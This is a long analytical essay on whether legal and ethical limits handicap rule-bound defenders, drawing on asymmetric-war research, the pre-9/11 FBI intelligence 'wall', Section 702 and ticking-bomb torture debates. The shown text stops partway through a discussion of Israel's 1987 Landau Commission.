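# Rule-bound defenders against unconstrained attackers: what legal and ethical limits cost, and how far they would handicap aligned AI

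## How rules can cancel a defender's advantage

An asymmetric conflict is one between sides of very unequal strength, such as an army against guerrillas or a large company against a handful of hackers. The stronger side usually has more money, more people and better information, but it also works under laws, ethical prohibitions and approval procedures that the weaker side often ignores. Police need a warrant to search a bomb-maker's flat, for example, while the bomb-maker follows no such procedure. Soldiers and detectives have long complained about this, and some people now expect the same problem with artificial intelligence, where a defensive system that obeys the law might lose to a system that does not. Whether the complaint is right depends on how much of the stronger side's advantage the rules remove and how much they help it in return, both of which are hard to measure.

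A rule-bound defender is a state, firm or AI system that gives up some effective actions because law, ethics or procedure forbids or delays them. An unconstrained attacker accepts no legal or ethical limits, although lack of money, lack of skill or fear of arrest may still hold it back. The incumbent advantage is the lead in money, people, information and lawful access that an established defender starts with. "Defender" here means the established party, wherever the fighting takes place. France therefore counts as the defender in the Algerian war of 1954–62, though many Algerians would have called it the attacker.

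A rule weakens a defender only to the extent that the same defender would have done better without it. This is hard to judge, and people tend to blame the rules for losses that have other causes. If an officer wrongly believes that the law forbids him to pass on a file, the loss comes from his misreading, and repealing the law might change nothing. If he passes the file on and nobody opens it, the organisation is at fault. If the file is in a language that no one in the office reads, the office lacks the means to use it.

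### What a rule costs and what it returns

A rule can weaken a defender in several ways. Most obviously, it can forbid an action that works. In the South African War of 1899–1902, the British army held Boer civilians in concentration camps to cut guerrillas off from the people who fed and informed them. *How the Weak Win Wars* (Arreguín-Toft, 2001) reports that as many as 28,000 women and children died in the camps. An army that follows the laws of war cannot use this method. A rule can also delay an action, as when a suspect moves out before the judge signs the warrant. It can also keep information from those who need it, as when an officer has a recording but may not play it to the colleague who is looking for the speaker.

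Finally, an attacker can exploit the defender's rules. After the British took Bloemfontein in March 1900, the surviving Boer commanders met to decide whether to surrender. They were closely divided, and according to Arreguín-Toft, faith in British civility tipped them towards guerrilla war, which left their farms and families in British hands. They were wrong about the British, who put Boer families in concentration camps. But their reasoning was sound as far as it went, because a fighter who expects restraint from his enemy can take risks that he otherwise could not.

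Rules also help a defender, again in four ways. First, people cooperate with a defender they trust. An article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on military affairs, describes a democratic ideal of counterinsurgency (the fight against an armed rebellion) in which the government has to convince the population that its authority is legitimate and uses force sparingly. Villagers who do not fear a patrol may warn it about a mine. Second, rules can prevent errors, since a judge who insists on seeing the evidence before signing a warrant will sometimes notice that the address is wrong. Third, rules give a defender control over its own agents, because a soldier who must account for every shot finds it harder to use his rifle for private revenge. Fourth, rules make a defender's promises credible. Enemy troops have more reason to surrender to an army with a record of feeding its prisoners than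 to one with a record of shooting them.

The drawbacks of rules are easier to trace than the benefits, which biases the usual argument about them. An arrest that a rule prevented can be tied to a date and a name, while an informant who came forward because the police had behaved decently for ten years may not know that this was his reason.

### A small model

A little arithmetic shows how large the costs would have to be before they cancelled a big lead. The model is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Let R be the defender's resources divided by the attacker's. Let h be the share of the defender's effectiveness left under the rules, so that h = 1 means the rules cost nothing and h = 0.3 means they take away seven tenths. Suppose that each side's chance of prevailing is proportional to the effective resources it brings. For every unit on the attacker's side the defender then has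 hR, and the chance that the defence holds is

hR / (hR + 1).

| Share of effectiveness left (h) | Defender has 2 times the attacker's resources | 10 times | 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 91% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 83% | 91% |
| 0.3 | 38% | 75% | 86% |
| 0.1 | 17% | 50% | 67% |

A defender with ten times the attacker's resources holds 91% of the time if the rules don't reduce its effectiveness, and still holds 75% of the time if they reduce it by 70%. The sides are level when hR = 1, so rules cancel a tenfold lead only if they reduce the defender's effectiveness by 90%. A defender with only twice the attacker's resources has even odds once the rules halve its effectiveness.

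If keeping the rules also multiplies R by a factor g, because allies, informants and recruits join the side that behaves well, the odds become hgR to 1, and the rules help the defender overall whenever hg is greater than 1. For example, if a rule reduces the defender's effectiveness by a fifth but increases its resources by half, the defence holds 92% of the time, slightly more than the 91% with no rule. At h = 0.3, resources would have to more than triple to offset the rules' effect. Doubling them would raise the chance of holding only from 75% to 86%. A defender who abandons the rules to raise h from 0.3 to 1 ends up worse off if doing so loses it more than seven tenths of its resources.

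This picture is too optimistic in at least one way, because it covers only a single contest. A counterterrorism service has to stop every attack. If ten independent attacks each have a 91% chance of failing, the chance that all ten fail is about 39%. If each has a 75% chance of failing, it is about 6%. A reduction in the defender's chances that looks tolerable in one encounter can be ruinous over a series, though a defender who has to stop every attack is at serious risk even without the rules.

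The other weakness is that h is a single fixed number. This works for a rule that slows everything down a little, but it works poorly for one that blocks the only search that would have found a bomb. The right value also depends on the attacker. One who studies a rule will shift his effort to where it most restricts the defender, so a rule that does little harm against an average attacker may take away nearly all of the defender's effectiveness against a well-informed one.

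### Wars between the strong and the weak

The largest body of evidence on how often the stronger side loses its lead comes from wars. Most of the modern discussion starts with *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (Mack, 1975), which opens with a puzzle about Indochina. France had held the region for more than sixty years with a locally based army of about 15,000. Between 1946 and 1954 it sent nearly 200,000 men against Vietnamese guerrillas and lost. The United States then sent half a million and also withdrew.

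Mack explained this by what each side had at stake. Guerrillas in a distant country cannot invade the great power, so they can neither defeat it militarily nor threaten its survival. The war is "total" for the guerrillas but "limited" for the great power, which has other aims competing for money, men and attention. As casualties and taxes mount without a victory in view, people at home start to ask why they should bear them. The guerrillas win if they last until the great power's government can no longer persuade its own side to continue. The battle of Dien Bien Phu, which broke the French will to fight in 1954, involved only 3% of the French forces in Indochina. At the height of the ground war in 1968, American troops in Vietnam were less than 0.25% of the American population.

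In the formula's terms, the great power never fielded most of R. That is a serious handicap, but law had little to do with it. How much of the great power's strength its leaders could use depended on political will, and a government with no legal scruples would also have had to decide what the war was worth.

In his account, moral outrage depends largely on the interests people believe to be at stake, and fades where survival is the issue. He observed that the Allied bombing of Dresden in the Second World War provoked no moral outrage in Britain, while the use of napalm and defoliants in Vietnam provoked a great deal in the United States. If he is right, prohibitions restrain a country more in a war of choice than in a war for survival, which is roughly the opposite of what someone who fears that rules will lead to national ruin would expect.

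Breaking the rules could also hurt the defender. In the Battle of Algiers in 1957, General Massu destroyed the network of the FLN, the Algerian independence movement, through widespread torture. The FLN never regained the military initiative, but France still gave up Algeria within about four years. Mack wrote that Massu's methods played an important part in stirring up opposition in France, but that the main cause of the opposition was the burden the war placed on the French themselves. Algiers is therefore weaker evidence that torture loses wars than it may seem.

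#### Matching and opposite strategies

Arreguín-Toft doubted that stakes explain so much, and offered strategy as his own explanation. He argued that strong states often fight for distant places as though their own survival depended on it. He also argued that a theory of stakes cannot explain why some unequal wars end quickly and others drag on, or why weak sides have won more often over time.

He used the Correlates of War collection, a standard dataset on wars, for the years 1800 to 1998. He counted a war as asymmetric if one side's population multiplied by its armed forces was at least ten times the other side's. In practice, he halved the strong side's figure, because strong states have commitments elsewhere, and then required a ratio of at least five to one. This threshold is not quite the same as R = 10, because multiplying people by soldiers means that a state with a little over three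 times as many of each already passes. The United States had about ten times North Vietnam's population and ten times its troops, which comes to 49 to 1 after the halving.

By this measure weak sides won nearly 30% of the wars. He sorted each side's strategies into a direct approach, which targets the enemy's armed forces and so his capacity to fight, and an indirect approach, which targets his will to fight. For the weak side, the indirect approach is guerrilla war. For the strong side, it is what he called barbarism, the systematic violation of the laws of war, mainly through attacks on civilians. In the 173 wars where he could establish the strategies, the strong side won 76% of the time when both sides took the same approach, but the weak side won 63% of the time when they took opposite approaches. Wars with opposite approaches also lasted longer, an average of 4.86 years against 2.69.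 He thought this delay helped the weak side because the strong side's public expects a quick victory and loses patience when it doesn't come.

Those percentages mean that the strong side's odds of winning fell from about 3.2 to 1 to about 0.6 to 1 when it met an opposite strategy, a loss of about four fifths of its effective lead in the formula. So a large lead can disappear, and strategy alone may be enough to cause that. The result needs some caution because the shares he reports for each half-century imply only about 22 opposite-approach wars out of 170, so the 63% rests on roughly 14 victories by the weak side. Most of the strong side's defeats, about 36 out of 50, came in wars where the approaches matched. He also counted stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the strong side. The correlation is statistically significant, but he said it would not establish the cause without close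 study of individual wars.

His results are also hard to apply to the question of rules, because barbarism appears in both groups of wars. He counted it as a matching approach when used against guerrillas, where he expected the strong side to win, and as an opposite approach when used against a conventional defence, where he expected the strong side to lose. The 76% of matching wars that strong sides won therefore includes both armies that fought other armies and armies that terrorised villages. That makes it wrong to treat the 76% as the success rate for keeping the rules, or the 37% that strong sides won in the other group as the rate for breaking them.

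Arreguín-Toft's account of Vietnam separates these things better than the totals do. The bombing of North Vietnam from 1965 to 1968 hardened the resistance it was meant to break. He classed it as barbarism because it continued after the American defence secretary had concluded that it did not work. The Phoenix programme, which killed leaders of the Vietcong (the communist guerrillas in the South), was by his account the most successful American initiative of the war, and he classed it as mild barbarism. Small units of US Marines also lived in villages with local militia and patrolled from there, within the laws of war. This worked militarily, but it was slow, and time favoured the guerrillas. If a lawful method can win but takes years longer, how much the law handicaps a defender depends on whether the public will wait, so Arreguín-Toft advised governments to prepare their publics for long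 wars.

Several other American handicaps in Vietnam had nothing to do with the laws of war. The army had trained for a land battle in Europe. Corrupt South Vietnamese officials embezzled supplies for the fortified hamlets to which their government had moved villagers. Washington limited its use of force for fear that China would enter the war. A general may resent that limit as much as a legal one, but repealing the laws of war would not have removed it.

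Arreguín-Toft concluded that a policy of barbarism can win a military campaign but "invariably backfires" when the aim is lasting political control. "Invariably" is stronger than his evidence for this point, which is a quick look at wars since 1945, with Algeria as the example. The British used barbarism in the South African War and won.

#### Democracies and autocracies

If rules make wars harder to win, the states with the most rules should lose more of them. In *How Democracies Lose Small Wars* (2003), Gil Merom argues that democracies lose these wars because an influential part of the public will accept neither the casualties nor the brutality that victory would require. His main cases are France in Algeria, Israel in Lebanon and the United States in Vietnam.

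Mack had been more doubtful. He granted that open societies seem more exposed to protest, and noted that the American bombing of Laos caused less controversy than the war in Vietnam because the military kept the press out. But Portugal was a dictatorship, and its ruling elite still quarreled over the war it was fighting in three African colonies, while thousands of Portuguese emigrated. In the spring of 1974, after Mack finished the body of his article, a coup brought down the government, and the new one soon dropped Portugal's claim to the colonies.

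Merom's three cases are all democracies, so they can't show whether autocracies would have done better. Lyall (2010), in *Do Democracies Make Inferior Counterinsurgents?*, raised this objection to most of the earlier research. He also pointed out that democracies typically fight insurgents abroad, as occupiers in wars of choice, whereas most autocracies fight rebels at home. A raw comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the type of government from the effect of the type of war. Using a new dataset of insurgencies from 1800 to 2005, Lyall matched democracies with autocracies in otherwise similar circumstances. He found no relationship between democracy and either the outcome or the length of the war.

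This is the best single piece of evidence against the simple version of the complaint, that free societies lose because they are too decent to win. It is not conclusive, since later statistical studies have had mixed results, and failing to find a difference among a limited number of wars does not prove that there is none. It is even weaker evidence about any particular rule. France was a democracy when its soldiers tortured prisoners in Algiers, so type of government is only a rough measure of restraint. Even with a perfect measure, the result could mean either that the rules hinder a defender very little or that they hinder it a good deal but bring benefits of about the same size. In the second case, a defender could still gain by dropping a rule that does more harm than good and keeping the ones that help.

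We cannot distinguish between those readings using win and loss totals from two centuries of wars, because the totals do not show what officers wanted to do and which rules stopped them. To do so, we need an episode that investigators have reconstructed almost hour by hour, documenting the rule, the action it blocked and the damage.

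## The wall between intelligence and criminal investigators before September 2001

Investigators later reconstructed the months before the attacks of 11 September 2001 in detail, partly to find out whether a legal barrier known as "the wall" had kept the FBI from finding some of the hijackers. The wall separated the FBI's intelligence investigators, who watch foreign spies and terrorists to learn what they are doing, from its criminal investigators, who gather evidence for a trial. By 2001 members of al-Qaeda were often under both kinds of investigation.

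The two most important accounts are *Legal Barriers to Information Sharing* (2004), which Grewe wrote as a staff lawyer for the 9/11 Commission, and *A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information* (2006), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General. The commission was the official inquiry into the attacks, and the Office of the Inspector General is the department's internal watchdog.

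### How officials built the barrier

The wall began as a remedy for government abuses. From 1956 to 1971 the FBI ran a covert programme against domestic organisations and dissidents, and FBI director J. Edgar Hoover authorised unlawful wiretaps. After Congress and the press exposed such practices, Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 1978, which created a special court to approve surveillance of foreign powers and their agents inside the United States.

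Investigators seeking an ordinary search warrant must show probable cause that someone has committed or is committing a crime. Investigators seeking a FISA warrant must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and a terrorist group can count as a foreign power. Before September 2001, the government also had to certify that "the purpose" of the surveillance was to obtain foreign intelligence.

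A prosecutor without enough evidence for an ordinary warrant might be tempted to have an intelligence colleague apply for a FISA warrant instead. To prevent this, courts held that foreign intelligence had to be the "primary purpose" of the surveillance. The leading decision, *United States v. Truong Dinh Hung* (1980), concerned surveillance that predated FISA, but later courts applied its reasoning to the act. If prosecutors became too involved in an intelligence case, the FISA court could refuse to renew the warrant and a trial court could throw out the evidence.

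For years officials managed this risk informally. In 1994, after the CIA employee Aldrich Ames was arrested for spying, Richard Scruggs decided that FBI agents and prosecutors had been in contact far too often during the investigation. Scruggs ran the Justice Department's Office of Intelligence Policy and Review, which took FISA applications to the court (the "FISA office" below). He proposed that agents get his office's permission before they spoke to prosecutors, and that a "Chinese wall" divide investigators as well as lawyers. The FBI and the department's Criminal Division objected. In July 1995, after a year of argument, Attorney General Janet Reno issued a compromise.

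Reno's procedures were more permissive than their later reputation suggests. They did not make Scruggs's office the gatekeeper, as he had proposed, and they required the FBI to tell the Criminal Division about evidence of significant federal crimes. The tightest limit was that agents needed approval from Washington to consult local federal prosecutors. In practice, the restrictions soon became much stricter than the written procedures required.

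| Matter | What the 1995 procedures provided | What happened in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of a significant crime | The FBI had to notify the Criminal Division | Agents asked the FISA office first, and it usually advised against contact |
| Advice from prosecutors | Allowed, if prosecutors did not direct the surveillance | FBI staff believed that mere contact could cost them a warrant |
| Sharing among FBI agents | No restriction | Separate intelligence and criminal agents on bin Laden cases |
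| Reports from other agencies | Not covered | FBI staff treated them as behind the wall |

Scruggs had lost the argument over the text, but his office continued to control the FBI's access to prosecutors, and the FBI went along with it. The FBI's deputy director told agents that going to prosecutors without the office's permission was a "career stopper". In 1997 a working group considered having Reno reissue the procedures, but decided that repeating them more firmly would achieve little. Between 1999 and 2001 three official reviews found that the procedures were not working as intended. Reno turned down reform proposals in October and December 2000 because the FISA office would not agree to them.

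By then the FISA court had imposed limits of its own. Osama bin Laden was already under criminal indictment, so from December 1999 the court approved some surveillance of his network only if nobody passed the results to criminal agents or prosecutors without its permission. In 2000 the Justice Department admitted to errors in about 100 FISA applications. In many of them, the government had assured the court that separate teams were handling the intelligence and criminal investigations, when agents were working on both. The court responded by requiring everyone who read the material to sign a form acknowledging the limits, which one FBI supervisor called "a contempt letter". In March 2001 the court barred another supervisor from submitting affidavits.

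Compliance also took staff time. While investigating the October 2000 bombing of the USS Cole, an American warship, the FBI assigned several analysts just to track the signed forms. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, could not easily tell which of its reports drew on FISA surveillance, so it labeled all its counterterrorism reports with a warning not to share them with criminal investigators without permission.

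### The search for al-Mihdhar and al-Hazmi

Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi were among the five men who crashed American Airlines Flight 77 into the Pentagon. The NSA picked up their movements in December 1999, and in January 2000 al-Mihdhar was followed to a meeting in Kuala Lumpur, where the participants were photographed. The NSA sent its reports to other agencies, including the FBI, but warned them not to share the reports with criminal investigators. The CIA did not circulate its reports on the surveillance.

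On 11 June 2001 an FBI analyst showed three of the photographs to New York agents who were investigating the Cole bombing. The agents asked why the men were being followed and photographed. She had read the NSA reports and seen the warning, so she told them "the wall" prevented her from saying more. A CIA analyst in the room knew far more about the meeting but volunteered nothing. He later said he was not authorised to answer the FBI's questions about CIA information.

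As a result, the New York agents did not learn that al-Mihdhar had an American visa, that al-Hazmi had flown to the United States in January 2000, or that a source had placed al-Mihdhar with a suspected organiser of the Cole attack.

The NSA's warning required the FBI analyst only to ask permission, and she did not ask until late August. Grewe found that the Attorney General's original order for such warnings did not cover these reports. The NSA had marked everything related to bin Laden because sorting the reports was too much trouble. The CIA's information carried no such warning. The 1995 procedures did not apply either, since they governed only what the FBI had collected in its own intelligence investigations and what it told prosecutors.

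On 22 August the analyst and a colleague discovered that al-Mihdhar had entered the United States again on 4 July. The government put al-Mihdhar and al-Hazmi on a watchlist two days later, and on 28 August the analyst asked the New York office to find al-Mihdhar. When one of the Cole investigators saw the request and wanted to help, she told him that the wall excluded criminal investigators and that he had to destroy his copy. She said that an FBI legal unit agreed that only intelligence agents could take part. Yet she had already obtained permission to share the NSA reports with criminal investigators. Grewe concluded that the agent could legally have received all the information and joined the search.

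The June meeting was probably the better opportunity. If the agents had learned then what the CIA knew, they could have asked for al-Mihdhar to be put on the watchlist before he returned on 4 July. By 28 August, only two weeks remained before the attacks. The men might not have been hard to trace, since they had lived in San Diego in 2000 without hiding their identities. They had also lodged with an FBI informant, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hijackers in San Diego Weren't Hiding*. But the Inspector General found that the FBI conducted its August search "without much urgency or priority", Dawn reported. Letting one more agent join the search might have changed that, but finding two hijackers might not have stopped the other seventeen.

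### The Moussaoui laptop

On 15 August 2001 the FBI's Minneapolis office learned that Zacarias Moussaoui, a French citizen who knew little about flying, was taking lessons because he wanted to "take off and land" a Boeing 747. The agent on the case suspected a hijacking plot and opened an intelligence investigation. Immigration officers arrested Moussaoui the next day for overstaying his visa. He had a laptop and a bag of papers, which the agent could not examine without a warrant.

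The agent described similar facts to a local federal prosecutor, who replied that they came close to justifying a criminal search warrant. FBI headquarters thought the evidence of a crime was too weak, so the Minneapolis office tried to get a FISA warrant instead. That required evidence that Moussaoui was working for a foreign power, so the FBI asked the CIA and its own offices in Europe for help finding a connection.

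Agents in Minneapolis wanted to open a criminal investigation alongside the intelligence one. Headquarters refused because it feared this would make the FISA court less willing to grant a warrant. No law or procedure forbade a parallel case. The agents also asked headquarters to get permission from the FISA office for them to approach the local prosecutor, but the 1995 procedures required permission from the Criminal Division instead. Headquarters neither corrected the mistake nor asked either office for permission.

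Once headquarters decided that it could not connect Moussaoui to a foreign power, it no longer had any reason to keep prosecutors away and could have tried again for a criminal warrant. Witnesses later said that nobody had thought of doing so. Headquarters planned to deport Moussaoui without searching his belongings.

The actual rules mattered more in the Moussaoui case than in the search for al-Mihdhar. FISA required a link to a foreign power, and the procedures required permission to consult the local prosecutor. The Inspector General judged that probable cause "was not clear", so a judge might have refused either warrant. The FBI never found out, because it submitted no application and the Criminal Division never received a request. The Justice Department's Inspector General reported in the 2005 edition of the review, which blacked out Moussaoui's name, that headquarters had consulted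 four FBI lawyers about the FISA request. None spoke to the agents in the field.

The agent believed Moussaoui's laptop or papers might contain his plans. An early search would have given the FBI more than three weeks to follow any leads in them to the other plotters.

### The Phoenix memo

Kenneth Williams, an FBI agent in Phoenix, wrote to headquarters and the New York office on 10 July 2001. He suspected that bin Laden might be sending students to American aviation colleges so that they could later attack civil aviation. As evidence, he described several men under investigation who had studied subjects ranging from aircraft maintenance to flying. He recommended that the FBI list the colleges and contact them, ask other intelligence agencies for information, and seek authority to obtain student visa data.

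The wall did not stop anyone from reading this memo. The Phoenix office took until 27 July to enter it into the FBI's computer system, and the Inspector General found that most of the people named on it never saw it. The system alerted people only to tasks assigned specifically to them, and searching it for other documents was so cumbersome that few employees did it. Williams foresaw legal problems with his recommendations, because they might amount to racial profiling and he did not know whether the FBI could review the visas of thousands of students. Headquarters never got far enough with the recommendations for those objections to matter.

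Even if officials had read Williams's memo promptly, they might not have prevented the attacks. Williams marked it "routine" and expected a response to take at least a couple of months. He had in mind people learning where to hide a bomb on an aircraft or how to sabotage it, rather than hijackers flying a plane into a building. The memo might have helped most in the Moussaoui case, since it was addressed to the same headquarters unit that dealt with Minneapolis a few weeks later. It would not have linked Moussaoui to a foreign power, but it would have given the unit another reason to worry about a suspicious flight student.

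### Rival explanations

John Ashcroft, the Attorney General in 2001, told the 9/11 Commission that the wall was the most important structural obstacle to preventing the attacks, OODA Loop reported. He blamed the 1995 procedures and an earlier memorandum by Jamie Gorelick, Reno's former deputy. Grewe answered that Gorelick's memorandum applied to only two cases, neither of which still existed in 2001, and that the procedures did not govern the decisions made that summer.

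Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Gorelick sat on the commission that employed Grewe, and Ashcroft's deputy had reaffirmed the 1995 procedures on 6 August 2001. Still, the text of the procedures supports Grewe, and so does earlier evidence. The Inspector General found in 1999, before anyone needed to assign blame for the attacks, that officials "largely misunderstood" the procedures. Michael Rolince, an FBI official, told a congressional hearing that agents in some offices "perceived 'walls' where none actually existed", according to Government Executive's *FBI agent* (2002).

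Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as the wall. The 1995 text explains very little of what went wrong in 2001, but the wall explains more if it includes the FISA court's orders, the NSA's warnings and the fear they produced. The Inspector General used this broader meaning, writing that the analyst held back information "because of the wall – and beliefs about what the wall required". In the legal commentary *9/11*, Taylor places much of the responsibility on judges. In his view, Gorelick was trying to guide investigators through complicated rules that the courts had created.

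Another explanation concerns the agencies rather than the law. In *Spying Blind* (2007), the political scientist Amy Zegart argues that the CIA and FBI failed to adapt to terrorism after the Cold War because of their structure, culture and career incentives. The Inspector General's findings fit this argument well. Supervisors often left headquarters within two years, and analysts received little training. In New York, a squad of as many as 25 people shared one secure telephone. Headquarters staff were generally unfamiliar with the 1995 procedures, so many of them must have known about the wall only from what others told them.

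Organisational failure is the best single explanation, because it covers all three episodes, including the Phoenix memo, where no rule was in the way. But it does not explain why so many people thought the rules barred more sharing than they did. They probably made this mistake because an agent who shared too much might lose his career or the surveillance, while one who shared too little risked almost nothing. In those conditions a sensible employee stays well within the rules, and newcomers may mistake his caution for what the rules require.

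Reading the rules too broadly therefore did more damage in 2001 than the rules themselves. The people who made the rules still bear some of the blame, because the Inspector General had called the procedures vague in 1999 and Reno let the most cautious office in her department block their reform. Some of the fear was also well founded. FBI staff described cases in which the FISA office had made them shut down surveillance because an investigation had become too criminal. A rule that reliably scares people away from actions it allows does more harm than its text suggests.

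### Taking the wall down

In October 2001 Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which required only that foreign intelligence be "a significant purpose" of FISA surveillance and allowed intelligence officers to consult law enforcement officers openly. In November the FISA court nevertheless ordered the government to keep following the 1995 procedures. In May 2002 it accepted new rules on sharing information but refused to give prosecutors a significant role in FISA surveillance.

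The government appealed to the FISA Court of Review, which had never heard a case before. In November 2002 that court ruled that neither FISA nor the Constitution had ever required the wall, so the government had restricted itself for two decades under a mistaken reading of the law. But lower courts and the Justice Department had shared that reading, so officials had reason to fear losing a warrant. Grewe doubted that any real reform would have been possible before the attacks.

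The Federation of American Scientists concluded from her work that if the law was not the problem, changing it may not be the solution. The Congressional Research Service's *Sharing Law Enforcement and Intelligence Information* reports that most experts nevertheless thought new statutes were essential. The experts have a point, because Reno's department had spent years trying and failing to correct the misreading by other means. By 2004, according to many accounts the Inspector General received, the FBI and the FISA office had become much more aggressive in seeking warrants. That suggests the fear had faded, although it does not show that wider sharing prevented any attacks.

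Private companies can also hesitate to share information because they fear legal trouble. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects firms from lawsuits if they follow its terms when passing technical signs of a cyberattack to the government or to each other. They must first remove personal information that they know is unrelated to the threat. Congress let the act lapse at the end of September 2025, revived it temporarily about six weeks later, and then extended it to 30 September 2026. A gap in this protection can discourage sharing even if no company is ever sued, because a cautious company lawyer has the same reason to hold back as an FBI agent had in 2001.

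The wider dispute about intelligence and criminal investigations now centres on Section 702, which Congress added to FISA in 2008. It allows agencies to collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that the agencies target hundreds of thousands of people a year, and that the government says more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on this surveillance. The agencies also collect messages from Americans who are in touch with those foreigners, and FBI staff can search for these messages without a warrant. Critics think this lets investigators use an intelligence power to avoid the ordinary warrant, the danger FISA was meant to prevent.

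In a letter quoted in Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*, more than two dozen advocacy groups said that officials had abused Section 702 to spy on protesters, members of Congress and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. FBI director Kash Patel has replied that the bureau's searches are now "over 99 percent compliant". A critical commentary, Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, cites press reports that an undisclosed FISA court ruling criticised agencies for using filters to find Americans' messages without logging this as a search. If those reports are correct, Patel's figure leaves out the searches most likely to break the rules.

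Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, a week after the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up a House bill to renew it. That bill would have required FBI lawyers, rather than supervisors, to approve searches for Americans' information. Reform groups want the FBI to get a judge's warrant for these searches instead, which would restore part of the separation that Congress removed in 2001.

So far the lapse has had little measurable effect. Existing court orders allow collection to continue until 17 March 2027. According to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton testified late in 2026 that the number of foreign communications collected had not fallen substantially. His testimony is credible because he was arguing for renewal and had no reason to play down the damage. But it does not show whether agencies share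 less of what they collect. Nor does it show how much harm losing the power would do, since companies must still hand over the data. Clayton warned that some might start to refuse, though McDaniel reported that people on all sides of the debate expected companies' legal challenges to fail.

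## The ban on torture and the ticking-bomb argument in Israel and the United States

No one can lawfully authorize torture, whereas an FBI agent could usually ask for permission to cross the wall between intelligence and criminal investigations. The United Nations Convention against Torture, which Israel and the United States have both ratified, allows no exception for war or any other public emergency. Critics of the ban fear that torture will one day be the only way to save a city.

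Their usual example is the ticking bomb, in which police have caught a man who planted a bomb in a crowded city. He refuses to say where it is, and hundreds of people will die unless the police torture the answer out of him. Luban (2005), in *Liberalism, Torture, and the Ticking Bomb*, complained that nearly all public discussion of torture starts from this story and never gets beyond it. The British politicians Theresa May and Boris Johnson appealed to such cases when they gave evidence to a parliamentary committee, according to the Prindle Institute (2022), an American ethics centre.

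### Testing the ticking-bomb argument

The conclusion that the police should torture the man depends on five conditions:

- There is a bomb, and it will go off soon.
- The police have the right man.
- He knows where the bomb is.
- Torture will make him tell the truth in time.
- Nothing else will find the bomb.

In the story all five are certain, but real interrogators have to estimate each of them. If each has an independent 80% chance of being true, all five hold only about a third of the time. At 90% each, the figure is 59%. These numbers are invented, but they show how an officer who is fairly sure of each one could still often torture someone for nothing.

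Luban examined a real case from 1995, in which police in the Philippines tortured a Pakistani bomb-maker and learned of an al-Qaeda plot to blow up eleven American airliners. They tortured him for weeks and broke most of his ribs. When they started, they had heard only of possible threats against the Pope, so they cannot have been torturing him to save the airliners. They also probably did not need to torture him, because they had seized a laptop with details of the plot.

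A German kidnapping in 2002 comes closer to the ticking-bomb scenario. Police had watched a law student, Magnus Gäfgen, collect the ransom for an eleven-year-old boy, but he would not say where the boy was. Frankfurt's deputy police chief, Wolfgang Daschner, had a detective threaten him with severe pain, and Gäfgen gave the location within minutes. But he had killed the boy days earlier, so the threat could not save him.

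A short deadline also makes a captive's answers less reliable. If the bomb is set for noon, he can give a false address at eleven, and interrogators may discover the lie too late. Interrogators with time to check his answers are harder to fool, but they also have more time to find the bomb in some other way.

Police shoot suspects on uncertain evidence, so uncertainty alone does not rule out torture. A small chance of saving a city might outweigh the certain suffering of one man. Luban replied that this reasoning has no natural stopping point. A 1% chance of saving a thousand people saves ten lives on average, which would seem to justify torturing nine people. If one prisoner in fifty knows where a terrorist leader is hiding, the same reasoning may justify torturing all fifty, and then their children if the prisoners won't talk.

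Some philosophers avoid this by treating torture as self-defence. They argue that a bomber who stays silent is still carrying out his attack, so the police may use force against him as they would against a gunman. This argument rules out torturing the children and the forty-nine prisoners who know nothing. I think it is the best moral argument for an exception, but it works only if the police can tell the bomber from the others.

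The American philosopher Henry Shue conceded in "Torture" (1978) that torture might be permissible in an imaginary ticking-bomb case. He still wanted it to remain illegal, so that anyone who believed he faced such a case would have to justify himself at trial. In "Torture in Dreamland" (2006), he argued that the concession had been a mistake, because no government could be competent at torture while using it only rarely. Breaking a determined captive within hours takes skill, which interrogators can acquire only through training and practice. Luban had raised the same problem a year earlier, asking who would teach the techniques and which doctors would keep the captives alive.

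Someone can therefore believe that torture is morally permissible in rare, extreme emergencies and still think the law should ban it absolutely. Mayerfeld attributes this view to the philosopher Jeff McMahan.

Alan Dershowitz, a Harvard law professor, argued in *Why Terrorism Works* (2002) that American officials would torture in a ticking-bomb case whatever the law said. He wanted the law to require them to get a "torture warrant" from a judge first, which would create a record and make someone accountable. He expected this to reduce the total amount of torture. Whether he was right depends on whether torture under warrant would replace secret torture or add to it.

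### Israel's written exception

In 1987, Israel tried to write an exception to the ban on torture. In 1984, officers of the General Security Service (GSS), Israel's domestic intelligence agency, had killed two captured bus hijackers and covered it up. After that and a case involving a false confession, the government appointed a commission of inquiry under Moshe Landau, a former president of the Supreme Court. The commission found that GSS interrogators had for years used physical pressure on suspects and lied about it in court.

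Israeli law makes it a crime for an official to use force to extract information. To justify some force in interrogations, the Landau Commission (1987) relied on the necessity defence, which excuses breaking the law to prevent serious harm when there is no other way. One of its examples, quoted in Amnesty International's *Israel and the Occupied Territories* (1996), was a bomb about to explode in a building full of people. The commission said interrogators should start with psychological pressure and tricks. If those failed, they could use moderate physical force, but never torture. The commission set out the details in a secret part of its report.

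The exception already covered more than the ticking-bomb example. The commission held that an attack did not have to be imminent, as long as it might happen at any moment, so the argument no longer required a known bomb. The category of suspects was also broad. Critics quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Israeli Critics Find Lapses in Report on Shin Bet* pointed out that officials had read "hostile terrorist activity" to include displaying flags, throwing stones and belonging to the Palestine Liberation Organization.

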